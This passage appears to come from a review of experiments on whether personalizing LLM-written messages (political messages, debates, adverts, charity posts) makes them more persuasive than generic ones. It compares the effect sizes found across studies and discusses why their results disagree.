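More detailed prompts might help, but Simchon and colleagues included a paragraph defining Openness in their prompt, and the matching effect with ChatGPT was still small. This comparison is only suggestive, because rewriting a political advert is a different task from writing about a holiday.

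Matz and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not include a comparison with professional copywriters. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) compares LLMs with human experts for readers matched on Openness or Neuroticism. That comparison matters as much as the one with generic adverts for a company deciding whether to replace its copywriters.

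## What have other experiments found about personalization by AI?

Several later experiments, many with far more people than Study 4, compared personalized AI messages with generic ones. The largest found a gain of about 5% from personalization, and two other large ones found no clear gain. Some smaller experiments found bigger gains, and in one, personalization made an AI assistant less persuasive.

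### Political messages from GPT-4

For *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, including age, religion, occupation, party and ideology. Most of them then read a 200-word message by GPT-4 about digital privacy, renewable energy, sanctions on China or support for NATO. About 64% of participants got a matched message, which drew on one to nine of their attributes. Smaller groups got a generic message, a mismatched message written for attributes they didn't have, or no message. Everyone then answered five questions about the issue.

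Support for the message's position was 4.83 percentage points higher among people who read matched messages than among those who read nothing. The increase was 6.20 points for generic messages and 3.12 for mismatched ones. Matched messages did not differ significantly from either alternative. The p-value for matched against generic messages (0.226) implies an interval of roughly −3.6 to 0.8 points for the matched effect minus the generic effect, which is consistent with a small gain from personalization but not a large one. Giving GPT-4 more attributes did not significantly help, and no attribute worked significantly better than another.

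The results varied a lot by issue. On NATO, matched messages raised support by 5.62 points and mismatched ones by only 0.96, but generic messages raised it by 8.37, nearly three points more than matched ones. Generic messages also did significantly better on China (11.94 points against 7.29). On privacy the differences were not significant, and on renewable energy no message had much effect, perhaps because nearly everyone already supported it.

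Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three reasons why tailoring didn't help. The best arguments on these issues may appeal to most people. GPT-4 may also represent a demographic group's beliefs inaccurately. And even if it gets the average right, it may reduce a group to its most common opinion, so a message for Democrats sounds stereotyped to many Democrats.

### The exchange of letters

Teeny and Matz responded in October 2024 with a letter titled *We need to understand "When" not "If" generative AI can enhance personalized persuasion*. According to the reply by Hackenburg and Margetts, they objected that GPT-4 had not personalized the messages enough, and that "simple sociodemographics" are a weaker basis for personalization than "rich psychological characteristics". In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) summarize the reasoning behind the second objection. If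 people don't care much about their age or occupation, a message built around it has no special appeal to them.

Hackenburg and Margetts accepted that the personalization was slight. Readers of matched messages were only about 4 percentage points more likely than readers of generic ones to say the message would persuade someone "somewhat similar" to them. They also agreed that their result didn't show that AI personalization is ineffective in general. But they called the objection to demographics puzzling, because decades of research link party, race, age and gender to political attitudes. Campaigns also have this kind of data but rarely have personality scores.

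The NATO result suggests that the personalization was sometimes strong enough to matter. The matched and mismatched messages came from the same prompt and differed only in the attributes GPT-4 received, yet their effects differed widely. Demographic and psychological data are also less distinct than the letter implies, because ideology was one of the ten attributes and Matz and colleagues had used it for their own climate speeches.

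### A second test of single messages

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on politics in schools with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view, or for one side if the person had no clear view. Some participants read a generic message and some a message tailored to their demographics and politics. Others had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4, and control groups got no persuasion on the issue.

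Nearly all the approaches shifted attitudes, typically by 2.5 to 4 points, and tailored messages had no clear advantage over generic ones. Argyle and colleagues say they could reliably detect differences of 2 points or more. But a 2-point gain from personalization would be very large compared with those shifts. The experiments would probably have missed a gain of 10% or 20%, which would be less than one point.

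The researchers also used software to compare the texts. The messages GPT-4 had tailored differed from the generic ones in wording but made largely the same core arguments, which may be why tailoring made so little difference.

### Debates and conversations

The best-known result in favour of personalization comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, by Salvi and colleagues (2025). They had 900 Americans debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes on topics such as school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

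The headline figure compares personalized GPT-4 with human opponents who had no personal data. Participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterward were 81.2% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 (interval 26.0% to 160.7%). This means that when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. These figures combine the effect of personalization with any advantage GPT-4 has over people even without personal data.

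With personal data about its opponent, GPT-4 had 81.2% higher odds of persuading them than a human did. Without the data, its odds were 21.9% higher than a human's, which was not a significant difference. Personalization therefore raised GPT-4's odds by about 49% (1.812 / 1.219). Salvi and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 for this comparison, which implies a 95% confidence interval from almost no gain to more than double the odds. With only 150 debates in each of the two groups, the true gain could easily be much smaller than 49%.

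Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), measured the gain from personalization far more precisely. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 LLMs for an average of nine minutes. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

The researchers tried three ways of personalizing. The first put the person's initial opinion and their written explanation of it into the prompt. The second trained models on past conversations, together with participants' opinions, explanations and demographic details. The third used a separate model with the same kinds of data to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies.

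Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalization added an average of 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. No personalization method added more than one point in any experiment. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence had a larger effect, adding 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive.

The experiment did not use personality scores, so its result doesn't directly test the approach of Matz and colleagues. But someone's own explanation of why they hold an opinion is arguably more useful for changing that opinion than knowing that they are extraverted.

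### Real donations

Caffier and Kleinberg, with Olga Stavrova, ran two experiments in which 658 and 642 Americans each read six social media posts for cancer charities and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Humans wrote half the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the rest. Each personalized post was written for one of 24 groups defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity.

In the first experiment, personalized posts did not raise significantly larger donations than generic ones. In the second, the average personalized post received 13.7% of the bonus and the average generic post received 11.1%. Personalized posts therefore received about 23% more, a difference of only about a quarter of a cent.

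It isn't clear that AI personalization produced this gain, because the donation figures combine posts by people and by GPT-4.5. The researchers reused the AI posts from the first experiment but recruited new human writers, who wrote for people like themselves. Caffier and Kleinberg think this closer fit between writer and reader explains the better result. If so, the human posts may have gained more than the AI posts, although the difference between the two was not significant.

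In the second experiment, participants rated the generic AI posts 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness, the matched ones 4.93 and the mismatched ones 4.55. Readers evidently sensed when a post was meant for somebody else, but they found posts for people like them no more persuasive than generic ones, so the whole matching effect came from the lower ratings for mismatched posts. The mismatches were also extreme. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man got a post meant for young, non-religious, left-leaning women.

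### Experiments from 2026

Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, made one of the most direct comparisons between personality-tailored and untailored AI messages. Ninety people recalled five moments from the past week and rated exercise messages GPT-4o wrote for those moments. Half the versions of the system were given the person's Big Five scores. Messages written with the scores were rated no better than those written without them.

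People who saw a larger share of tailored messages gave higher ratings overall, so Hofer and colleagues suggest that personalization might work through repeated exposure. But each person's share depended on when the system sent messages and was not assigned at random, so something else about those people or their situations could explain the link.

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, tested personalizing an AI's style separately from personalizing its arguments. They asked 240 people to rank three similarly attractive stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a particular ranking, and then rank them again. For some people the AI matched its manner to their personality, and for some it framed its arguments around their demographics and values. Everyone got the same evidence, and the kind of personalization did not affect which ranking the AI argued for.

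Matching the style did not reliably change people's decisions, but framing the arguments did. With framing, 59.2% of people reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it. This increase is much larger than in the political experiments, although the choice was also unusually open because the researchers had picked stocks with no obvious favourite. The experiment combined values with demographics, so it can't show whether the psychological data caused the increase.

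Yazan and colleagues found that tailoring could make an AI assistant less persuasive. In a fictional scenario about flood defences, an assistant based on GPT-5.4 gave 407 people arguments against an expert recommendation. The tailored version used analogies from the person's work, studies or hobbies. The assistant was most persuasive when it was neutral in tone and untailored. Adding either tailoring or a warm tone weakened the effect, while adding both roughly restored it. However, the tailoring was conspicuous, with explanations that opened "Let me explain it based on your background in" a particular field. Hackenburg and Margetts, by contrast, instructed GPT-4 to hide its tailoring.

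### Why do the results disagree?

In *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* (2026), Teeny and Matz offer a framework that compares such studies by the source and type of personal data, the complexity of the personalization and how the message reaches people. According to Kellogg Insight, they think demographics may be too broad to be very useful and expect more precise psychological data to work better. They also warn that too much personalization could backfire if it feels invasive.

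The table sets out some of these differences, along with the outcome each experiment measured.

| Experiment | Personal data | Format | Outcome | Personalized against generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, Study 4 | One Big Five trait | Single advert | Ratings, stated spending | Better for Rome, unclear for sneakers |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographics, politics | Single message | Attitudes | No significant difference |
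| Argyle and colleagues | Demographics, politics | Single message | Attitudes | No clear difference |
| Salvi and colleagues | Demographics, politics | Debate | Attitudes | Better, but imprecise |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinions, reasons, demographics | Conversation | Attitudes | About 5% better |
| Caffier and Kleinberg | Demographics, politics, religiosity | Single post | Donations | Better in one of two experiments |
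| Hofer and colleagues | Big Five | Single messages | Ratings | No difference per message |
| Rahman and colleagues | Demographics and values, or Big Five | Conversation | Decisions | Better with demographics and values only |
| Yazan and colleagues | Work, studies, hobbies | Conversation | Confidence in experts | Worse in a neutral tone |

The type of data used for personalization does not neatly explain the results. Personality data made no reliable difference in two of the 2026 experiments, while basic demographics were enough for a gain in the GPT-4 debates. Hackenburg and Margetts cite work by Tappin and colleagues, who found that targeting by demographics and politics, without an LLM, beat untargeted messages on some issues. As Argyle and colleagues explain, that team used pre-tests to find out which messages worked for which groups. An LLM given only a list of attributes lacks that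 evidence.

How the model uses the data may matter more. In the stock experiment, tailoring worked when it changed the framing of the arguments but not when it changed only their style. Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in writing style between GPT-4's personalized and unpersonalized arguments, and suspect the model chose different issues to raise. This would also fit the Rome adverts, which could offer different activities to different readers.

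In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot live readings of people's heart rate and pupil size. Participants moved further towards the chatbot's position when it had the readings. But the study had only 24 participants. The chatbot also had extra instructions to adapt its tone when it received the readings, so the data alone may not explain the result.

If ratings exaggerate persuasion, experiments that measure attitudes or behaviour should find smaller gains from personalization. The political experiments are consistent with that, but the stock experiment is not. There, personalized arguments changed people's decisions without making them rate the AI as more trustworthy or its advice as more correct, so ratings can evidently miss an effect too.

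Subject matter may explain why tailoring worked for a holiday in Rome and for stocks but added little in politics. People want different things from a holiday, whereas the best case for NATO may be much the same for everyone. Prior opinions might matter too, since firm views are harder to change, but tailoring also didn't help in the flood-defence scenario, where participants had no prior opinions.

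The comparison message is the explanation with the most direct support. Yazan and colleagues describe three experiments by Lin and colleagues in which an AI personalized its political arguments for every participant. In a later analysis, personalization looked like the most effective strategy, but a fourth experiment added a group without personalization and found no significant difference between the groups.

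The benefit of personalization also depends on how good the generic message is. In Study 4, the prompt for the generic message was a single line asking for a short advert. For their generic message, Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 that it was an expert in political persuasion and should choose its arguments, tone and style to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring has much less room to improve on a message written that way.

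Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were about 3 points more persuasive than a single message, although Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage. Conversation may also reduce the benefit of having personal data in advance. A model given no information about someone at the start can still respond to the objections they raise, so even an "unpersonalized" conversation is partly tailored.

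In the GPT-4 debates, the model had less opportunity to infer participants' beliefs from their arguments, because the researchers had randomly assigned the side each person argued. Demographic data may therefore have been more useful there than in an ordinary conversation, though chance could account for much of the difference.
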